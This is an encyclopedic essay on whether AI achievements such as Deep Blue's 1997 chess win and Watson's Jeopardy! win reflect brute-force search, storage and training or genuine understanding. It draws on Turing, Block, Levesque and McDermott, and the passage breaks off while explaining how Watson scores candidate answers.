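# Brute-force scale or understanding as the explanation of AI successes at games and question answering

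## Brute force, statistical association and understanding

When a computer program beats people at a game, a quiz or an exam, people usually explain its success in one of two ways. One explanation is scale, meaning that the program examined more possibilities, stored more text or used more computation than any person could. The other is that the program in some sense understands the game or the questions. The debate reached a wide public in 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and again in 2011, when IBM's Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two of the show's most successful players. It has since extended to programs that learned Go by playing against themselves, to reading tests, to language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that pass professional exams, and to mathematical questions whose answers nobody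 had recorded. The two sides often argue about different things, because "brute force" and "understanding" each have several meanings.

### What counts as brute force

Brute-force search means finding an answer by examining a very large number of possibilities, with little selection among them. Examples are a thief trying all thousand combinations of a bicycle lock and a chess program working through millions of continuations, most of them bad, before it moves.

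Critics also apply the phrase "brute force" to storage. A quiz program with millions of pages on its disks may find an answer because some author wrote it down years ago. Since language models arrived, critics have applied the phrase to training too. Before a language model answers anything, its makers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, until it predicts the next word well. When a user asks a question, the model may consult no library and try out no alternatives, because the heavy computation came earlier. A system can rely heavily on one of search, storage and training and little on the others, so the complaint of "brute force" means little until the critic specifies which one is meant.

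Storage and training often rely on statistical association, in which a program learns to link words or features from how often they occur together, regardless of what they refer to. A program that has counted which words appear together in enough novels will connect "Ahab" with "whale", though it has no record of what a whale is. Sceptics often suspect that a successful program has learned only associations of this kind.

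### What counts as understanding

In the weakest sense, a system understands a subject if it performs reliably in it. In a stronger sense, the system must have an internal model of the subject's parts and how they fit together, and use that model to reach its answers. In the most demanding sense, words must mean something to the system itself, or there must be something it is like for the system to grasp them. John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man follows a rulebook to write Chinese that he cannot read, concerns this last sense.

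An example from arithmetic distinguishes these senses. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagined a person who cannot add, shut in a room and given slips of paper with twenty ten-digit numbers on them. The person could find the totals with either of two books. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and continues until reaching the printed total. Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and a few rules for working along the columns and carrying. Both books give the same totals. A person using Book A only looks up the answer, but Levesque argued that a person who has learned Book B is literally adding. That person may still never have heard of numbers, and so may know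 the structure of addition without knowing what the marks mean.

### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later versions mostly drop the man and woman and ask the judge to tell a machine from a person. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with about 10^9 binary digits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes of questioning.

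Turing chose conversation because it can cover any subject, and because teachers already use it to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imagined examiner questions the writer of a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the writer answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote its sonnets out of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing did not want to hold machines to a stricter standard than people. He replied that Jefferson's standard, strictly applied, leaves each of us certain only of our own mind, and that people get along by politely assuming that everyone thinks.

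Machines now pass versions of the Turing test. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that judges took suitably prompted language models for human as often as they did actual humans. In an earlier experiment with the older model GPT-4, *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025), only one participant mistook the machine for a person when there was no time limit. Temtsin suspected that short time limits explained the passes elsewhere, but they do not explain the results of a later experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), which also had no limit. Its games ran from 30 to 100 minutes, although judges asked only about five questions on average. Of 36 judges facing ChatGPT 5.2, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided.

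The passes have not ended the argument, partly because a pass depends on the judge as well as the machine. The Finnish judges relied heavily on slang and missing commas as signs of a human writer, and judgements based on these cues were wrong much more often than right. Those based on a respondent's memories, feelings and tastes did slightly better than chance.

### A table with every answer in it

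The philosopher Ned Block attacked the idea behind the Turing test in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), when people already knew that human judges could be easily fooled. He recalled ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting ranked keywords. If a user typed a sentence containing "father", ELIZA returned one of its stock lines about fathers. Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

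Block therefore removed the judge and considered the best version of the proposal he could construct, that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that a typist could get through in an hour and keeps those in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. The machine never says anything foolish, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer came up with every clever remark it makes. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised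 a similar objection in 1956.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on how the system produces it. In his chess example, Jones, who has no gift for the game, plays Black against one grandmaster and White against another at the same time, relaying each grandmaster's moves to the other. Observers who do not know his method think he is a genius.

A table listing every possible quiz clue would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^20 = 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, roughly the number of protons in the observable universe. Nearly all of these are gibberish and could be left out. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Stuart Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) reaches nearly the same figure by assuming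 that each English word carries about 5 bits of information, since 20 words then carry 100 bits and 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. Levesque estimated that the largest store engineers could build in 2009 would hold around 10^20 numbers. A table with one entry for each grammatical 20-word clue would be about ten billion times larger than that.

A table for conversation would have to be far larger. At ordinary speaking speed, Shieber's assumption implies that each extra second of talk multiplies the table's size by about 100,000. He calculated that a memory as large as the universe, storing one bit in each of the smallest physically meaningful units of volume, could cover 37 seconds of conversation. A ball of storage one mile in radius, at a more realistic density, could cover less than six seconds, or about nineteen words.

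Block anticipated this objection and himself put the number of strings for an hour's test at 10^1500. To get that number he guessed, "utterly arbitrarily", that only 10^15 of the 20-word sentences make sense. If that guess were right, a table for single clues would fit on real disks, but a million people each writing one answer every second would need about thirty years to write it. His main reply was that size does not matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible.

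That reply works against a definition, but much less well against the use of conversation as evidence. Because of Shieber's arithmetic, someone who meets a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour can be sure that it isn't using such a table. Other critics have attacked the thought experiment itself. Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), argued that anyone who appeals to the table must mean an exhaustive one, with no vaguely imagined tricks to shrink it, and may not fill it by having thinking beings act out the replies. Block's programmers come close to breaking the second rule, though he held that a table produced by cosmic accident would be just as stupid. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agreed with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but thought his reason was wrong, and that the machine's linguistic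 behaviour reveals the lack.

No actual machine is a pure lookup table. People can always ask a question that no one has asked before, so a system that copes with new questions must generalise, using some rule that treats new cases like old ones. That is still far from understanding in any but the performance sense. ELIZA generalised too, since one rule about "father" covered every sentence that contained the word. Levesque argued that any system compact enough to exist that always gives the right sum must actually add. Addition is a demanding case, however, because one wrong digit spoils the answer. A quiz player can win while getting many clues wrong, so cruder rules may be enough.

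### How to tell the explanations apart

A program could answer a clue correctly because it has stored a copy of the clue, because it strongly associates two of the words, or because it understands the subject. If all three explanations make the correct answer equally likely, the answer gives no reason to prefer one over the others. This problem is worst with narrow tasks. Levesque pointed out that a speaker who only ever repeats "I love the Yankees!" is indistinguishable from a fanatical baseball fan.

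Better evidence of whether a system understands can come from the pattern of its errors, its answers to altered questions, how well its ability transfers to new tasks, and inspection of its internals.

Errors are evidence about how a system works because different mechanisms fail in different ways. A misprint in Levesque's Book A makes a single total wrong. If the small table in Book B gives 7 + 8 as 14, every sum that needs that pair comes out wrong by a predictable amount. A question-answering system that relies on association should tend to answer with names that often appear near the words of the question, even when those names cannot be correct. People make this kind of mistake too, so an odd error supports one explanation only if the rival explanation makes that error unlikely.

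A tester can alter a question, as Turing's examiner did with the sonnet, either by rewording it so that the answer stays the same or by changing one detail so that the answer changes. This exposes shortcuts, which are surface cues that give the right answer without the ability the test was meant to measure. It also helps with contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, because a model that has memorised the original should do noticeably worse on a fresh variant of equal difficulty.

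Transfer means keeping an ability when the task, wording or subject changes. The rules in Book B need only a small extension to handle thirty numbers, while Book A has no page for them. The Finnish experiment was a mild test of transfer. Segersven and Henttonen predicted that the model would do worse than in English, because Finnish makes up much less of the training text, but it did not. Finnish is still in that text, so the result is good evidence of broad, reliable performance and weak evidence of anything deeper. They cite an earlier experiment with rock climbers in which a model had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

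Inspection directly examines a system's internal processing, which is what Block said matters. Engineers can read the code of a chess program they wrote, but nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside a neural network. Researchers therefore train probes, small models that read a specific piece of information out of the network's internal activity. A probe may find information that the network never uses, so careful studies also change the activity and check whether the answers change. Inspection also requires some idea of what to look for. Block thought his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but he admitted that he could not say what the richness consists in.

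Scale and understanding may also be compatible. Daniel Dennett put to Block the view of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the job of intelligence is to stop search from exploding. On that view, an internal grasp of structure lets a system go far on limited resources, and a system with less of that grasp needs more resources. Block answered that human minds may only postpone the explosion for long enough to get by, in which case people too rely on some mixture of the two. A network trained to predict far more text than it can store may do best by learning the structure behind the text, so that it acquires a grasp of the subject through heavy computation. Whether that happens, and in which systems, is an open question. Turing saw no conflict between scale and understanding, because he thought that complaining about a lack of variety in a machine's behaviour was only complaining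 about its lack of storage.

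## Deep Blue and chess by search, 1997

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York in May 1997. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in Philadelphia fifteen months before. The label "brute force" fits Deep Blue better than most machines, and it is easy to check in chess because the rules are exact, so anyone can work out how many possibilities a machine would have to examine. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by three of its builders, also explains in detail how the machine worked.

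### How the machine chose a move

A chess program treats the game as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again. No computer can follow the branches to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function, which rates a position without searching further. It then works back to the root, giving each position with White to move the highest score among its continuations and each position with Black to move the lowest, on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. Finally, it plays the move with the best outcome that the opponent cannot prevent.

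Chess programmers count search depth in half-moves, or single moves by one side. A position has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking 12 half-moves ahead means 35^12, or about 3.4 × 10^18, lines of play. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second. At that speed, examining every line before choosing a move would have taken about 850 years.

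Alpha-beta pruning, an idea from the 1950s, removes most of this work. Suppose the program has searched one of White's moves and found that White stays level whatever Black does. It turns to a second move and finds that one of Black's replies wins a knight. Black may have an even better reply among the other 34, but the program doesn't need to check them, because the first move is already better for White than losing a knight. It drops the second move and goes on to the third. This pruning never changes the final choice, because it skips only lines that cannot affect it.

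The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it tries the worst moves first, it saves nothing. If it always tries the best move first, it has to consider every move for one side but only one good answer by the other, so the work multiplies by 35 every two half-moves instead of every one. According to a formula by Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, the minimum for an even depth of d half-moves is 2 × 35^(d/2) − 1 final positions. For 12 half-moves that is about 3.7 × 10^9, or one line in every 900 million. Deep Blue could search that many positions in 29 seconds.

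Real programs come close to this ideal. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, cited chess programs whose trees were only 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimum size. They also tested a chess, a draughts and an Othello program. In most of the tree, when a position could be pruned, the first move tried was enough to prune it more than 90 per cent of the time. The programs achieved this by searching in rounds, each deeper than the last, and starting with the move that had come out best in the previous round. At the deepest level, where most of the positions are, they had no earlier round to draw on, so they used rules of thumb. Deep Blue's chess chips tried captures first, beginning with low-value pieces taking high-value ones, and then other moves, starting with the most central.

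Deep Blue ran on a computer with 30 processors, which controlled 480 specially built chess chips. One processor searched the top of the tree and handed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a few levels further and passed the positions they reached to the chips for the last four or five half-moves. The chips then followed captures and checks a little further, so that the evaluation function would not score a position in the middle of an exchange. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, or about a billion for all 480 together. The actual average was far lower because the machine could not keep all its chips busy with useful work. Campbell and colleagues put the efficiency of the full system at about 8 per cent in sharp positions and 12 per cent in quiet ones.

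In three minutes, Deep Blue's full-width search reached an average depth of 12.2 half-moves, considering every legal move except those that pruning ruled out. To guard against simple errors, the team decided against riskier methods that discard moves merely because they look bad. The term "brute force" fits this part of the search well. Pruning removed a very large share of the lines, but it did so by logic and needed chess knowledge only to put the moves in a good order.

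### Looking further along some lines

The rest of the search was more selective. Strong players follow some lines much deeper than any uniform search can go. The team had seen this when International Master Mike Valvo beat Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, in a correspondence match. Deep Blue therefore searched further along forcing lines, in which one side makes a threat and the other has only one or two adequate replies.

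The program did this with a system of credits. Each forcing or forced move could earn a side some credit, measured in quarters of a half-move, with more for a threat of checkmate than for a minor threat. Once a side's credit passed a limit of two half-moves, the program used the excess to search that line deeper. A single threat usually didn't extend the search, but a chain of them did. The program kept separate totals for White and Black because, with a shared total, the lines in which both sides played well would have grown out of control.

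These extensions reduced the full-width search depth by about two half-moves but let the machine search some lines much more deeply. The team tested a small version of the machine on the position before White's 37th move in game 2 of the 1997 match. A search with a nominal depth of 12 half-moves reached an estimated 29 to 39 half-moves along its longest lines.

### Scores and stored games

The result of a search, however deep, depends on the scores given to the positions where it ends. Deep Blue's evaluation function added up values for about 8,000 patterns that the chips could detect. Some patterns were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square, while others combined several facts. The value of a rook on a file (a column of the board), for example, depended on whether an enemy pawn stood in its way, what guarded that pawn, how central the file was and how many rooks stood on it. The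 program set the values before each search to suit the current position, and reduced some of them, such as the value of a safe king, as pieces came off the board.

Deep Blue also used stored chess knowledge. Joel Benjamin and three other grandmasters built an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. Outside this book, the program used a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games to give a bonus, worth up to half a pawn, to moves that strong players had played often, recently or with success. If one move's bonus far exceeded the others, the program could play it without searching. It also stored results for every ending with five or fewer pieces, though these were not critical in the match.

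Opening knowledge mattered in the last game, which began with the match tied. Kasparov chose an opening that he rarely played as Black and made a known blunder on his seventh move. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought he had probably played two standard moves in the wrong order. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. The deciding game is therefore poor evidence for either side of the dispute, because he lost it through a mistake in a line that chess players had already worked out.

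### Speed or chess knowledge

The 1996 version of Deep Blue had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. The 1997 version was about twice as fast. Under ideal pruning, each extra half-move of depth multiplies the work by the square root of 35, or about six, so doubling the speed adds only about 0.4 of a half-move, although programs generally play better the deeper they search.

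After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, its builders judged its searching ability acceptable. They left the code that divided the search among the processors largely alone and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from around 6,400 features to over 8,000. Many of the new features dealt with weaknesses that had shown up in the games against Kasparov or in test games against Benjamin, who had beaten a small version of the machine 2–0 before he became the team's consultant. The team set most of the values by hand, but raised those for pawns sheltering the king after an automatic tuning method showed they were too low.

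In its promotional material, IBM gave the hardware most of the credit. But Simon and Seirawan report in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997) that Benjamin and one of the machine's designers, Murray Campbell, claimed important advances in its chess knowledge. Schaeffer and Plaat, who followed the match as computer-chess specialists, thought the biggest improvements were in the evaluation function. Six games are too few to separate the effects of hardware and chess knowledge, especially since Schaeffer and Plaat believed Kasparov had played better overall and failed to convert his chances. Still, the winning machine differed from the one that lost in 1996 at least as much in what it could recognise on the board as in how fast it searched.

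Deep Blue's makers supplied its chess knowledge, such as the rule that a rook belongs on an open file, by writing it into the chips. Later programs that learned their own evaluation from play searched far fewer positions and played better.

### The pawn sacrifice and game 2

Kasparov's opinion of Deep Blue changed as he learned how it worked. In the first game of the 1996 match, the machine offered a pawn in return for a better position. Computers of the time were notorious for putting material first, and Kasparov wrote in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he could almost smell a new kind of intelligence across the table. He later discovered that the machine had calculated every line to the point where it won the pawn back six moves later, so it had not made a sacrifice. Kasparov asked whether a move is intelligent if a computer finds it for completely different reasons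 from his own, and said that he had no time to answer.

Kasparov used the discovery for the rest of that match, avoiding positions that gave the machine anything definite to calculate, and its play drifted. Once, he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. Even within chess, the machine could not apply what was in its database to a similar position, so it began calculating from scratch and found no good plan. Kasparov thought a human opponent would have seen that the change didn't matter.

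Kasparov tried the same strategy in game 2 of the 1997 match and steered for a closed position, in which locked pawns leave little to calculate. Deep Blue beat him with patient manoeuvring. At move 37 it could have won material by bringing its queen forward, but that would have given Kasparov counterplay, and it played a quiet bishop move instead. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov called this "a very human sense of danger". He had been more suspicious at the time. When asked whether people had intervened, he recalled the footballer Diego Maradona, who had credited an illegal goal to the hand of God. Nobody produced evidence of cheating, and the match's appeals committee found the suggestion groundless, as Christopher Chabris reported in *Brave New Chess World*.

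Schaeffer and Plaat explained the bishop move without assuming any human help. Deep Blue first favoured the queen move, but that move's score fell as the search went deeper. The machine's time-management rules allowed extra time in such cases, and it spent about 15 minutes on the decision instead of the usual three. By then it had searched deeply enough to find that the bishop move kept the gain in material without the positional cost.

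The evaluation function also contributed. One feature gave a rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn and so open the file later. Deep Blue had lined up both its rooks behind such a pawn, and Campbell and colleagues called the feature critically important in this game. The apparent long-range strategy therefore came partly from a rule written by a person and partly from a very deep search. Such rules let Deep Blue assess some long-term effects of pawn structure, which Kasparov had assumed a computer could not do.

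Deep Blue also made an error in this game that is typical of a searching machine. It allowed Kasparov to force a draw by perpetual check, in a line that ran slightly beyond its search depth. Neither player saw the draw, and Kasparov resigned. People following the game on the Internet found it soon afterwards. Kasparov explained that he had trusted the machine not to miss such a thing.

The columnist Charles Krauthammer, in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), argued that Deep Blue had passed a Turing test for chess in game 2, because grandmasters said they would have taken its play for a great human player's. Chabris likewise expected that masters who did not know the games would guess that a grandmaster had played White in games 2 and 6 and a computer had played Black. These judgements cover only two selected games, and a judge who saw all six would have had more evidence. In game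 1 Deep Blue made time-wasting moves that the commentators mocked, and in game 4 it again played without a plan for a while.

Krauthammer was also struck by Campbell's remark that nobody could work out exactly why the machine had made a particular move, because it searched billions of possibilities first. He saw in this the first hint of something like free will. But the processors finished their jobs in a slightly different order each time, so the same position could lead to a different move on a second run, and no person could read through billions of scored positions to reconstruct one choice. Both facts come from the size of the search and are not evidence of anything mysterious in it.

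### Did chess need thought?

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and be as moody as a person. If asked to play, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Ernest Davis recalled finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979.

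Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Deep Blue had won a match. In February 1996, after it had won a single game against Kasparov, he told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." The Spokesman-Review reprinted the story as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, because Deep Blue had shown only that chess could be played without deep thinking. In a later profile, Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he complained that Deep Blue's good play revealed nothing about how Kasparov sees and understands a board.

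Hofstadter was right to give up his belief that only general intelligence could beat the best players, since a machine without it was beginning to do so. It does not follow that chess requires no thought, because whether Deep Blue's procedure counts as thought was the point in dispute. Herbert Simon, interviewed for the same story, said that it did. He held that human thinking consists of recognising things and searching selectively, and that Deep Blue did both, with much more search and much less recognition than a person. In 1957 Simon had wrongly predicted a computer champion within ten years, and he now admitted that he had not foreseen how large a part brute force would play.

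John Searle, who devised the Chinese room argument, said that chess has a best move in every position, so a machine that finds good ones is no more remarkable than a pocket calculator. He also said that human intelligence requires consciousness. He is right in principle that a best move exists, but Deep Blue could not compute it, as the 850-year figure shows, and had to rely on estimates. Facts about chess do not affect his point about consciousness.

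IBM agreed with the sceptics, answering no to the question "Does Deep Blue use artificial intelligence?" on its website for the matches. Joe Hoane, one of the programmers, said that it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way". Richard Korf, in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that IBM had confused AI with the imitation of human thinking. Game-tree search with an evaluation function and alpha-beta pruning was among the first techniques the field produced, and Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Korf suspected that IBM was avoiding the label because broken promises had given it a bad name. The label has since recovered, and IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, credits the win to "brute force computing power" while presenting it as a step towards computers that simulate human thinking.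 In both cases, IBM's choice of words is weak evidence about the machine.

Kasparov most recently favoured scale as the explanation. In an interview quoted in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026), he said, "Brute computing force is ruling the world of AI."

### McDermott's reply

After the match, commentators said that Deep Blue understood nothing because it only searched "blindly" through millions of sequences of moves. Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed with the sceptics that the machine was not really intelligent but thought their usual reason was wrong. A year earlier, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

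McDermott answered that they were assuming that intelligent behaviour can come only from intelligent steps. If that were so, nobody could explain intelligence, because every explanation would contain more intelligence that needed explaining. A real explanation has to end in small operations that are not intelligent. The brain presumably works this way, since no single neuron shows any intelligence. So if engineers build a truly intelligent computer, its computations will look as blind as Deep Blue's.

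When people told McDermott that grandmasters do not examine 200 million sequences a second, he asked how they knew. They usually replied that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, but he pointed out that people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds. If a grandmaster's skill consists mostly of comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied in the past, the right position "just occurs" to the player, and observers call it insight. If a computer made the same 10,000 comparisons, everyone could see the work and would call it mechanical. McDermott held that if the unconscious version is intelligent, the visible version with the same results must be intelligent too.

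He drew a parallel with speech recognition. Programs of the day used hidden Markov models, a statistical method for inferring a hidden sequence, such as the words spoken, from a noisy signal. He argued that it would be silly to say people cannot recognise words this way just because they have never heard of such models and the words simply sound familiar, since nobody knows by introspection how they recognise a word.

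McDermott's first argument defeats the objection that Deep Blue's computation consists of blind steps, but it does not show which arrangements of blind steps amount to intelligence. Block's lookup table also consists of blind steps, and the argument gives no reason to call it intelligent. The second argument is limited too. If introspection is a poor guide, grandmasters' reports cannot prove that they do not search on a vast scale, but the argument gives no reason to think that they do, and McDermott tended to think that they do not. He established that a critic must point to something about how Deep Blue's computations fit together, as Kasparov did in 1996 when he observed that a trivial change of move order left it without a plan.

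### Aeroplanes and flapping wings

McDermott ended by writing that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. A year earlier, Hofstadter had used the same comparison to argue the opposite, that a player can bypass deep thinking just as an aircraft can fly without flapping. Hofstadter compared flying to playing chess and flapping to thinking, while McDermott compared flying to thinking and flapping to the human way of thinking. The comparison fits both claims, so it can't be used to settle which is right.

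The comparison with flight does show that a difference in method from people is not enough to prove that a machine isn't thinking. For the comparison to prove more, people would have to agree about what thinking is as readily as they agree about what flying is. Anyone can see that an aeroplane is flying, and no discovery about its engine would change that. Thinking about chess is different, because an observer who learns that Block's Jones only relays grandmasters' moves will rightly stop calling him a genius.

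Deep Blue does better than Jones under that kind of inspection. It worked out the consequences of its moves, evaluated them by criteria such as king safety and pawn structure, and chose accordingly. McDermott pointed out that chess masters could read a log of its computations, and that IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match because that would have been like bugging Kasparov's strategy talks. This supports the view that the machine had some internal grasp of the structure of chess, supplied by its makers and patchy in places, but it has no bearing on whether the game meant anything to the machine.

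### One game only

McDermott himself thought Deep Blue had little intelligence because it was narrow. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He considered the essence of intelligence to be breadth, the ability to respond creatively to many kinds of situation, and called the machine a "little bit" intelligent.

Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, traced this test to René Descartes, who thought people could expose a machine by trying to converse with it or by asking it to do something outside its speciality. Van Gelder did not accept that failing a test of breadth proves a total lack of intelligence. He argued that because the number of move sequences explodes, no simple brute-force machine could play good chess, so Deep Blue had to be choosing intelligently with knowledge taken from people.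 Alpha-beta pruning weakens this argument because it contains much of the explosion by logic, which lets a fast machine look 12 half-moves ahead in seconds with quite crude rules for ordering moves. Human knowledge contributed more to the evaluation function and the choice of lines to extend than to keeping the search manageable.

Van Gelder's stronger point was that chess is a different kind of task from conversation. Chess is a formal system, in which the legal moves are fixed, the result is clear, and nothing outside the board matters. In conversation, the right answer to "How are you doing?" depends on who is asking, in what tone, where and at what time of day. Nobody can list all the possible replies or write down in advance everything that might be relevant to choosing one, so a programmer has no ready-made tree to search and no obvious way to score the ends of its branches.

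## How Watson answered a Jeopardy! clue

Watson had to handle the kind of material that van Gelder thought Deep Blue never touched. *Jeopardy!* clues are in ordinary English, many contain jokes, and they can concern almost any subject. David Ferrucci, who led the project at IBM, wrote that such clues are too irregular to turn into axioms. His team therefore had no tree of legal moves to search and no exact test for a right answer. It built DeepQA, a question-answering architecture that collects many possible answers to a clue, gathers evidence about each one and combines the evidence using weights learned from old clues. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown et al., 2010) explained the design a few months before Watson's televised win.

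### The quiz and its penalties

Three contestants face a board with six categories of five clues, each worth a dollar amount. One contestant picks a clue and the host reads it out. A light then comes on, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. Anyone who presses too early cannot press again for half a second. A right answer adds the clue's value to the contestant's total, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others try. Contestants phrase their answers as questions, such as "What is *The Tempest*?", a last step that Ferrucci and colleagues treated as trivial. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, and categories that the host has to explain.

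Because of the penalty, a contestant needs to judge how likely an answer is to be right before pressing the buzzer. IBM's team therefore measured Watson by its precision at percent answered, which is the percentage of its answers that are right, given the percentage of questions it chooses to answer. Suppose a system would get 40 of 100 clues right if it answered them all, but it answers only the 50 it is most confident about. If its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, those 50 include all 40 right answers, and its precision is 80 per cent at 50 per cent answered. If its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, the 50 include only about 20 right answers, and its precision stays at about 40 per cent. If all clues had the same value, the system would finish 30 clues ahead in the first case and about 10 behind in the second, although its answer to each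 clue is the same in both.

The team based its target for Watson on nearly 2,000 past games. Winners typically answered 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 per cent on average and got 92 per cent of those right. These figures are not strictly comparable with Watson's test results, because human winners had to beat two opponents to the buzzer and the tests did not include the buzzer. The team judged that Watson would need to answer about 70 per cent of the clues, get more than 80 per cent of those right, and take three seconds or less for each.

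### Analysing the clue

*Building Watson* gives the example clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." The answer is Richard Nixon, whom his successor, Gerald Ford, pardoned after the Watergate scandal.

Watson first parsed the clue to work out the grammatical relations between its words. It then looked for the focus, the part of the clue that can be replaced with the answer to make a true statement. In the pardon clue, the focus is "He". Watson also looked for a word that gives the answer's type. One chess clue asks for a "maneuver" that dates from the 1500s, speeds up the game and uses two pieces belonging to one player. The type word is "maneuver", and the answer is castling. The pardon clue has only "He", which suggests that the answer is a man.

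Earlier systems usually worked from a fixed list of answer types, such as person, place and date. That approach suits *Jeopardy!* badly because its clues involve so many types. In a sample of 20,000 clues, IBM's team found 2,500 different words for the type of answer, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Watson therefore kept the type as a plain word, found possible answers first, and then checked whether they fitted.

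Some clues contain a smaller question inside them. In one example, the answer is the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. Watson could run the inner question through the whole system, get Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and then put those names into the outer question. It could also try several ways of dividing a clue and keep the division that led to the best-supported answer.

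### Finding several hundred candidates

Watson had no internet connection during play. It searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, literary works and other texts, using queries made from the words of the clue. *Finding needles in the haystack*, by Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, describes three ways it searched, each suited to a different relation between clue and text.

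Some clues match a whole article whose title is the answer. A clue about a country singer who was imprisoned for robbery and pardoned by Ronald Reagan in 1972 matches the Wikipedia article on Merle Haggard. Other clues contain the title of a useful article. The clue "Aleksander Kwasniewski became the president of this country in 1995" leads to the article on Kwasniewski, whose first sentence mentions Poland. For the remaining clues, Watson looked in any document for short passages that shared important words with the clue.

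Watson drew the candidate answers it would score from the results of these searches. It took the titles of matching articles, along with the names and phrases in each passage that had their own Wikipedia articles. This works because most *Jeopardy!* answers are famous things. In a sample of 3,500 clues, 95.5 per cent of the answers were Wikipedia titles.

Watson generated several hundred candidates for each clue, nearly all of them wrong. The team accepted this because later stages could not recover a right answer that was missing from the candidates. In a test on 3,344 unseen clues, which excluded wordplay puzzles and other special types, the right answer was among the candidates 87 per cent of the time. Search failures caused about three-quarters of the misses. One clue began "Star chef Mario Batali lays on the lardo" and went on to say that lardo comes from the back of this animal's neck.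 The chef's name dominated the search results because it was the strongest association in the clue and the search engines could not detect that it was irrelevant to the answer. The animal never appeared among the candidates.

Watson then applied soft filtering, a quick test that took little computation. A typical test estimated how likely a candidate was to be of the right type. About 100 candidates passed and went on to detailed scoring. The rest went straight to the final ranking, so Watson could still choose one of them, though with little evidence in its favour.

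### Ford against Nixon

Watson searched its texts again for each surviving candidate, this time requiring the candidate's name to appear along with the words of the clue. One passage it found for the pardon clue was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." The passage contains two presidents' names, so it could count as evidence for either.

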